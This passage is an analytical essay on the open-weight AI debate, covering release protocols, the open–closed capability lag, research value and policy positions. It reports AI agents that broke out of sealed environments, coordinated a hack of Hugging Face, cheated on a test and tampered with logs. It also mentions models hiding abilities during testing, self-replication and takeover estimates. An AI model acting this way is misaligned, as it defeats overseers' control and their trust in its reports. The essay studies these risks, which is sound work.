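3. The company works with others until society can withstand everyone having the model. Someone might publish a reliable detector for fraudulent emails, or the authorities might close firms that make DNA to order without checking what their customers want it for.
4. Once someone has certified that this is done, the company may release the weights.

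Marks thought Llama 2 made no serious new harm possible. He did not think the hackathon study showed otherwise, because it lacked a control group. Under his procedure, Meta therefore had nothing to repair and could release the model at once. At the other extreme, he imagined a model that could teach people to make a black hole out of rocks and air. Its developer could never publish it, because no defence against this exists.

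Marks only about half-endorsed his own proposal. He guessed that within a few years the best models would be able to cause catastrophes that society could not prepare for in time. In that case, his protocol would become "a ban on open source AI with extra steps". If progress turned out slower, as many supporters of open models expect, the protocol would require little more than a test before each release. He liked that a single rule would give each side what it wanted if that side's forecast was correct.

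His main doubt was about the evaluators, because a published model has millions of users, who may have tools as good as the evaluators' and will try many more things. One commenter went further and argued that nobody could ever establish the absence of new harms if the test allows any fine-tuning and any combination with other software, and that even closed models would fail such a test.

The same commenter noted that many small groups release models, often slight modifications of Llama, and could not afford such evaluations. Marks answered that the rule would cover only original models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This limit addresses the concern about small groups, but it also exempts modified models, including those altered to remove refusals.

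Marks's protocol also offers no clear incentive to finish steps three and four. A software company hurries to repair a flaw because the details will become public on a known date. The protocol sets no date, so a company that neglected its defences would face no pressure, and an official who never certified anything could never be blamed for a disaster. Marks suggested fining companies that delay. Ngo, who took the idea from Marks, preferred a fixed waiting period, during which people could use the model through its developer's service to strengthen their defences. He feared that bureaucracy and special interests would otherwise stall every release. But with a fixed period, the weights come out on schedule whether or not the defences are ready, which could be disastrous in a case like the black hole. Ngo wanted the rule only if open models seemed likely to catch up with closed ones.

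Neither version addresses what happens after release. A model that is harmless today may become dangerous when someone invents a better fine-tuning method or releases a stronger closed model that people can use alongside it. Another commenter put the chance of such a sudden jump at perhaps 1 to 5 per cent, and suggested accepting the risk because other dangers were larger.

### How long the lag is

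Marks thought the real lag was roughly two years. Llama 2 was slightly worse than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had come out 20 months before he wrote. The lag is about 16 months if measured only to Llama 2's release in July 2023, as most later studies would measure it.

The lag is now much shorter. In the latest measurement in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most other recent estimates are longer. They come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*; *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI); and *How far behind are open models?* (2026), a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks.

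| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | General, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | General, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Astral Codex Ten, August 2026 | General | About 6 months |
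| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of test. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not, and the LessWrong analysis suggests that developers of open models do so more. Private tests avoid this but may exaggerate the lag, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that sometimes set them up badly. The sources also disagree about the trend. The LessWrong analysis suggests that the lag has grown since January 2025, while AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from 6 to 10 months, where it had been for most of 2025. Alexander's six months is a fair middle figure, but if Marks was even roughly right, the lag has not been stable for as long as Alexander implies.

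All these studies compare models that the public can use. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would give defenders a longer lead if the laboratories used those models for defence.

In 2026, developments in hacking came close to testing Marks's third step. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could carry out sophisticated computer attacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI had similar abilities, and that simple tricks defeated its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic had in effect prepared society for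 a competitor's model, but had no control over when the competitor would publish it.

People disagree about whether five months was enough. Early in October, Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely and is not part of the rationalist community, wrote that little had changed since the release of GLM-5.3. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had become public in April. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software and several reported hacks followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely kept his view but admitted that he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word.

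His inference was weak from the start, because defenders had barely begun repairing software in April and had spent months on it by the time the public got GLM-5.3. Repairs also take time to reach users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published repairs to Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. So far, a lag of about half a year has helped against hacking, but with little margin. None of these attacks involved an AI that had escaped human control.

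### Whether closed models can be trusted

Marks assumed that the best closed model would be well behaved. He reasoned that anyone who expects a closed model to cause the first catastrophe should worry about that instead of open models. Later events have made his assumption harder to accept.

In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be working in separate, sealed-off environments, used an unauthorised message board, where agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face that lasted several days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported on the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents took four hours to find a way to cheat on the hacking test they were taking, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating,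 and also tried to tamper with logs. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

Agents that will tamper with logs to get a better score are poorly suited to guarding other people's computers. The incident also fits Ngo's view that the AIs to worry about are those already working inside important institutions. It counts slightly against Dickson's fear that laboratories would hide such events, since OpenAI let outsiders investigate. However, an attack on another company would have been hard to keep quiet. His prediction that companies would keep publishing has held up. OpenAI and Google both signed an open letter supporting open weights that summer, and the two leading open-weight models in Raschka's comparison came out in November and December.

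Alexander had already conceded that nobody knows how to align AI with its makers' aims. He took this as a reason to worry less about open weights. If the laboratories fail to solve the problem, he argued, their own models will be dangerous before open ones are, so hobbyists are not spoiling an otherwise safe situation. If the laboratories succeed, their models will have about six months to warn people and prepare before open models catch up, and will keep the advantage afterwards.

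This leaves out a third possibility, which Dickson's first post helps to identify. A laboratory might have a model it cannot trust but keep it harmless by watching it closely and limiting what it can reach. The model would then cause no catastrophe, but it could not be relied on for protection either. Some months later a comparable open-weight model would appear, and many of the people running it would take no precautions. Publishing the weights could therefore turn a contained danger into an uncontained one, and the lag would only delay this.

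### Lost control or surveillance

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks the lag cannot protect people for long. In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), he argued that once people can download sufficiently advanced models, either humans lose control or some humans keep it by watching everyone else. Such surveillance would mean "some portion of a panopticon" (a prison where a guard can see every cell) at best, and a dictatorship at worst. People who favour open weights for the sake of freedom would therefore end up with less freedom than if nobody had published the models.

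The argument assumes that AI will become far more capable. Mowshowitz observes that most supporters of open weights do not expect this, and he wishes they would say so. He does not say how capable a model must be before publishing its weights is too dangerous, and he admits that the threshold has turned out higher than he expected. But open models also progressed faster than he expected. That summer he thought they would probably match Mythos within a year, and GLM-5.3 came close within a couple of months.

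He also assumes that beyond some level of ability, defenders cannot keep up by protecting one target after another. Ngo partly agrees. Defenders may be able to repair computers as fast as attackers improve, but human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now, so Ngo expects attack to outpace defence in the long run as AI speeds up the invention of new weapons.

The comparison with freedom also depends on there being a less intrusive way to keep such models from the public. Dickson doubted that there was one. Governments have failed for decades to stop people sharing pirated films, and he thought that suppressing copies of a model would take severe penalties and extreme surveillance. Such measures would be unnecessary if companies never released the model, since watching a few dozen developers is much easier than searching everyone's computers. But every capable developer in every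 country would have to withhold its models and prevent their theft. Mowshowitz accepts that publication may be unavoidable, and in that case he advises preparing for the consequences.

Those who rely on the lead of closed models also face his dilemma, because much of the protection they describe is surveillance. Kokotajlo expected superintelligent systems to catch terrorists through unprecedented surveillance, with access to the data of American intelligence agencies. Marks's examples, filtering fraudulent emails and checking DNA orders, were far less intrusive. They affect the privacy of hardly anyone, and most people would accept both. Mowshowitz's case depends on the claim that measures like these will stop being enough, and the hacking of 2026 is too early and narrow a test to settle whether he is right.

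## What open models give safety research, and whether to campaign against them

Some safety researchers defend open weights because their own work depends on them. Beren Millidge set out this view in November 2023, when many people in his field thought publishing models reduced humanity's chances of survival and some were lobbying governments to suppress open releases. He thought nearly every release so far had done more good than harm.

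### Millidge's case for hands-on research

Millidge expected progress on alignment to come from many practical improvements over time rather than a theoretical breakthrough. Finding these requires experimenting on models by altering their weights and observing what happens inside them. He guessed that even the largest laboratories had no more than about 50 people each on this work, a few hundred in total, while universities and hobbyists had vastly more people capable of it. Laboratory staff might achieve more per person, but they work in big teams and follow each other closely, so they tend to explore the same ideas. Thousands of doctoral students and amateurs explore different ones, but almost none of them can study or alter the internals of a large model unless someone publishes its weights.

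He also argued that restrictions would slow safety research more than capabilities research. Companies have a commercial reason to fund capabilities research, much of which consists of gathering data and testing designs. People who build products can usually manage with ordinary access to a closed model. But interpretability research requires access to a model's internals almost by definition, and most methods of controlling a model's behaviour alter its weights or internal signals. A LessWrong commenter later argued similarly that safety researchers mostly try to verify the properties of a finished model, which a release gives them, while capabilities researchers study how to train better ones.

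Millidge illustrated the stakes by imagining a 2019 ban on publishing any more large models. Google's BERT would have been the last big open language model, and there would have been no GPT-2, Llama or Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Researchers could still have studied BERT and older image-recognition networks, but they would have lost almost all interpretability work on modern language models. That includes recent advances in separating a model's tangled internal signals into understandable parts, to which groups much smaller than Anthropic had contributed. The public experiments with safety training that followed the Llama leak would not have happened either.

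*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a more recent example of such work, examines whether the reasoning a model writes before it answers shapes the answer. This matters to anyone who hopes to catch a misbehaving model by reading its reasoning. The researchers used activation patching, which means replacing some of the model's internal signals during a run with signals from another run and checking whether the output changes. They found that changing the signals at key points in the reasoning could change the answer. Outsiders cannot use this method through a company's ordinary service, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes more generally that some interpretability and alignment research faces this limit.

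Millidge's decree shows the combined value of all the open models since 2019. A company deciding whether to publish one more needs to know what that model would add for researchers who already have the others, so the marginal standard applies to benefits as well as risks. Millidge doubted that researchers already had enough to work with. But he also suspected that, if the world could coordinate, it would do best to pause and learn what it could from models at around the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which open models passed long ago.

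He overstated his case when he wrote that almost nothing can be done to align a model through its ordinary interface. Even if that is true of alignment in the narrow sense, a lot of useful safety work can be done without access to the weights. The laboratory trials of biological uplift, for example, used closed models.

Others doubted that capabilities research gains so little from open models. They pointed out that after the release of Stable Diffusion, outsiders quickly invented better ways to control image generators and retrain them cheaply. They admitted that the effect had been weaker for language models.

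Millidge named two developments that would change his mind. One was open models overtaking the leading laboratories and advancing the frontier. This has not happened, but he assumed a significant lag between them, which has since shrunk from well over a year to a few months. The other was the release of agents that could escape their users and survive independently on the internet. In Palisade's replication study, open models copied themselves to weakly defended machines when told to, which is only part of what he described.

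### Which models researchers use

In 2025 a commenter on a post by Ryan Greenblatt looked for safety research that used DeepSeek's R1 and V3, then among the strongest open models, and found very little. Researchers were using much smaller models, such as one with 8 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. If that is typical, companies could keep publishing their best small models and withhold the large ones, and safety research would lose little. Small models will also reach dangerous levels of ability later than large ones. Companies also give up less by leaving biology out of a small model's training, the commenter argued, because customers who want broad knowledge choose a large model anyway.

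Commenters in the thread pointed out that researchers did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and predicted that researchers would move to somewhat larger models. One commenter saw a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter to safety research and some chance that they would matter a great deal.

*From Reasoning to Answer*, published that September, fits the commenter's account because it also used models trained to imitate R1 rather than R1 itself. But one study is weak evidence, and researchers may have moved to larger models since, as those who replied predicted.

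Millidge's account of who does this work has some support. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys interpretability for AI safety, and only one of its 27 authors lists a frontier laboratory as an employer. This is mild evidence, since academics are more likely than company staff to write surveys.

Researchers run the largest open models to measure dangerous abilities, as they did with GLM-5.3, but much of that work would be less urgent if the models were not public. A better reason to want large open models is that small ones may not have the same faults. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. They also say it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures, so the safety benefit of open weights depends partly on unproven methods.

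Companies could provide some of the same benefit through white-box access, which, as Neil Chowdhury and others before him have pointed out, lets researchers inspect a model without its weights being put online. Mowshowitz thinks this can be better than releasing the weights, provided companies do not repeat Meta's mistake of handing out download links, as it did with Llama 1. Greenblatt agrees that better access for safety researchers would make open weights substantially less valuable.

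So far this is more a proposal than a working substitute for open weights. Palisade was still asking companies for more access in December 2025. The following summer, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, but a visit of a few days after an incident doesn't let researchers try out ideas whenever they like. Millidge most valued having many people pursue unrelated ideas without asking anyone's permission. White-box access does least to support this, since a company that chooses its researchers can leave out its critics.

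*Position* (2025) proposes a compromise that would suit researchers who already work on small models. Any laboratory releasing a frontier model would also have to publish a small "analog" trained with the same data and objectives. Outsiders would study the small model and the laboratory would apply their findings to the large one, which would work only to the extent that the two models have the same flaws.

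### Greenblatt's weighing

Greenblatt's post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, contains the most explicit attempt to weigh these benefits against the harm. He estimates about 100,000 expected deaths a year from open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He weighs this against a later danger that he considers far larger. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average across the possible outcomes.

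He thinks open weights reduce that danger by letting people outside the companies do safety research and by letting the public see what AI can do, which may also make it harder for a small group to seize power with AI's help. He concluded that the benefits probably outweigh the deaths, but gave no figure for how much a release would reduce the risk.

The following arithmetic is not his. If a takeover killed all 8 billion people, 100,000 deaths would be equivalent to a 1 in 80,000 change in the chance of a takeover, or 0.00125 percentage points. A release that lowered the chance from 30 per cent to 29.998 per cent would save more lives in expectation than a year of added pandemic risk would take. If the added pandemic risk lasted ten years, the reduction needed to offset it would be ten times as large, but still only about an eightieth of a percentage point.

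This explains how someone can accept so many deaths and still favour release. But it also makes the verdict unreliable, because nobody can measure an effect that small or be sure of its direction. If the release instead raised the chance of takeover by 1 in 80,000, it would cause about 200,000 deaths in expectation and prevent none.

It could plausibly do so in several ways. Greenblatt himself worries that open weights help outsiders make AI more capable generally. One commenter suggested that a wave of bioterrorism could damage society's judgment at a critical time, as COVID seemed to. The same commenter said that a country like North Korea, which probably could not build a frontier model, might be able to retrain one. Another feared that a model could hide its abilities during testing, be published, and then spread out of control. Greenblatt also mentions a speculative effect in the other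 direction, that competition from free models might reduce the largest companies' revenue and so slow their progress.

If researchers seldom use the largest open models, publishing them brings less benefit, but even a small benefit could meet such a low standard. It is harder to show that publishing them does more good than harm.

Despite this conclusion, Greenblatt calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" and says that a company would be acting aggressively if it published such a model without a decision by an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly. He would also withdraw his support if he expected governments and companies to handle later risks competently, because open weights would then reduce less danger.

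### When Greenblatt would oppose release

Greenblatt expects open weights to become harmful on balance at higher levels of ability. He would probably oppose publishing a model that:

- speeds up AI research significantly, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast
- can replicate and adapt by itself
- significantly speeds up the development of new biological weapons, though he is less certain about this one
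- would reveal major technical advances that competing developers do not already know about

The best evidence on AI's ability to automate AI research concerns closed models. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed a letter saying that some companies may be close to automating AI research completely, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. If so, the best closed models are probably near or beyond Greenblatt's first threshold, and open models would follow within months at the usual lag.

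On replication, nobody has shown that the open models Palisade tested could adapt to resistance or keep themselves running for long. The same newsletter reports that SecureBio judged, with substantial uncertainty, that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a low risk for new kinds of biological weapon. Open models may now roughly match Opus 4.6 overall, since by September one rivalled Anthropic's next, stronger model at hacking. But hacking skill is weak evidence of skill in biology. Greenblatt thought most companies already leaked so many technical secrets that this threshold would seldom decide the matter.

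The evidence does not show that open models have crossed any of these thresholds, but the first two look close enough that they could be crossed within a year. Greenblatt thought it somewhat unlikely that large companies or governments would want to keep publishing models that capable, so he saw little need to campaign against it. But he acknowledged that a company might still gain from publishing them if free models increased demand for something else it sold. Nvidia, which sells the chips that models run on, has since become one of the most prominent defenders of open weights.

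### Whether to campaign

Greenblatt advises people worried about takeover not to campaign for or against releasing models that have crossed only the first biological threshold, the one behind his estimate of 100,000 deaths. By campaigning he means lobbying, organising employees, writing opinion pieces and the like. He doesn't object to people just saying they think a release is bad. He will not promote releases that cause so many deaths for an uncertain benefit, but he also thinks opposing them would be a mistake, because they probably help on balance and open models are popular with many important groups.

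He would rather press companies to be honest about their tests and to keep their promises, including any promise not to publish a model above a certain level. On this view, one may criticise a company for breaking its own rule against publishing dangerous models, but not for publishing one. The distinction is odd, but it makes sense if broken safety promises do lasting damage, whatever the merits of one release. He also wants companies that publish such models to remove virology from the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk by half or two thirds, and to support stricter checks on people who order DNA.

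In *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023), Sam Marks warned that safety advocates were making enemies of the many software developers who are deeply attached to open source by opposing it. He guessed that this was why concern about AI safety had struggled to gain support at MIT. Some of the hostility seemed unnecessary to him because safety advocates had argued carelessly and focused too much on open models. He preferred rules that would take effect only once there was evidence of danger, which people who disagreed about the future could all accept.

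In August 2026 Scott Alexander went further on Astral Codex Ten and proposed waiting for something to go wrong. He thinks the public hates to prepare for disasters but reacts strongly, often too strongly, after the first one. He concludes that safety advocates should use their influence only on dangers that won't cause a smaller disaster first. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions, so people have to prepare for it. But he expects that criminals will use open models to hack companies and cause billions of dollars in damage, and that governments will then act.

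Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. The median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero, and he argues that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects that an AI-assisted anthrax attack that killed two people would make the government ban everything. He acknowledges the strongest objection, that such attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that there may be no attempt between those two stages. He answers that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention.

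He says that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral, and he knows of none that has focused its campaigning on open weights. The Center for AI Safety fits his description. Its newsletter warned that attackers generally have the advantage over defenders but did not call for restrictions.

One reply from people who favour speaking out now is that a norm set while models are harmless would already be in place when it mattered. Greenblatt finds this unconvincing, since advocates would be fighting a large battle over a demand they do not really believe in, for a doubtful gain. A commenter on his post argued that people who call a release a terrible idea in advance will have credibility after it goes wrong. Both Greenblatt's advice and Alexander's still allow people to make such predictions. Another forum writer thought advocates should work out their demands before a crisis so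 that they do not waste it.

The most serious objection to waiting is that nobody can recall released weights. A ban after the first disaster would stop later releases, but people would still have the model that caused it and any stronger ones that companies had already released. Alexander's plan therefore works only if the early harm comes from models that the world can tolerate having around permanently. That seems likely for hacking, because people can repair software, but much less certain for pandemics, because the first successful attack might not be small.

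Mowshowitz also expects smaller disasters to come first, but doubts that they will be enough. Alexander lists the Hugging Face attack among the events that show how strongly people react after the fact, while Mowshowitz thinks the response to it suggests that little will change until people get hurt.

A more modest demand might avoid much of this dispute. One LessWrong commenter, who was not worried about the open models of the time, wanted every company that publishes a near-frontier model to say clearly what would make it stop publishing them. Such a commitment would define the "some point" that Ladish left unspecified, and companies that believe current models are safe could make it without giving anything up immediately.

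### The companies' letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 the argument reached a much larger audience. American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models, and on 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter against restrictions (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories by 2 August. The signatories came to include OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed, as well as the interpretability company Goodfire and the research group EleutherAI.

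The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is mostly about competition, cost and customers' control over their own technology. On safety, the companies admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They argue, however, that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that a broad community can find and repair faults, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions" but do not say when restrictions would stop being premature.

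Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, since few attackers are legitimate American businesses. He was more worried about authoritarian governments building powerful AI, whether or not they released the weights.

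Amodei asked instead for mandatory safety tests before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker models from startups and universities. He wanted the tests to apply worldwide, including in China. He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access favours defenders. In biology, a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case, as vaccine production did during COVID.

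Anthropic sells closed models, and one commenter on Greenblatt's post found it suspicious that people with large stakes in such companies so often consider open models dangerous. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his aim.

His proposal treats open and closed models alike until one fails. The developer of a closed model can then add safeguards outside the model and try again, but the developer of an open model would probably have to withhold the weights. Alexander noticed this too. The industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and he thought Amodei had left readers to draw the obvious conclusion. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks.

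Some evidence on who gains from broad access came in November, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a "marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Attackers were combining freely available hacking software, originally made for testing defences, with cheap open models or with closed ones from illegal resellers. One of these hacking programs was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC post, had recently said that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences were not yet mature.

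This supports Amodei's doubts about the letter, but it is weak evidence for restricting open weights. The agency found that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change. Some attackers bought stolen access to closed models, so withholding weights would have removed only one of the attackers' two sources of models. The report does not separate the attacks by source, so it does not show how many would have happened without open models.
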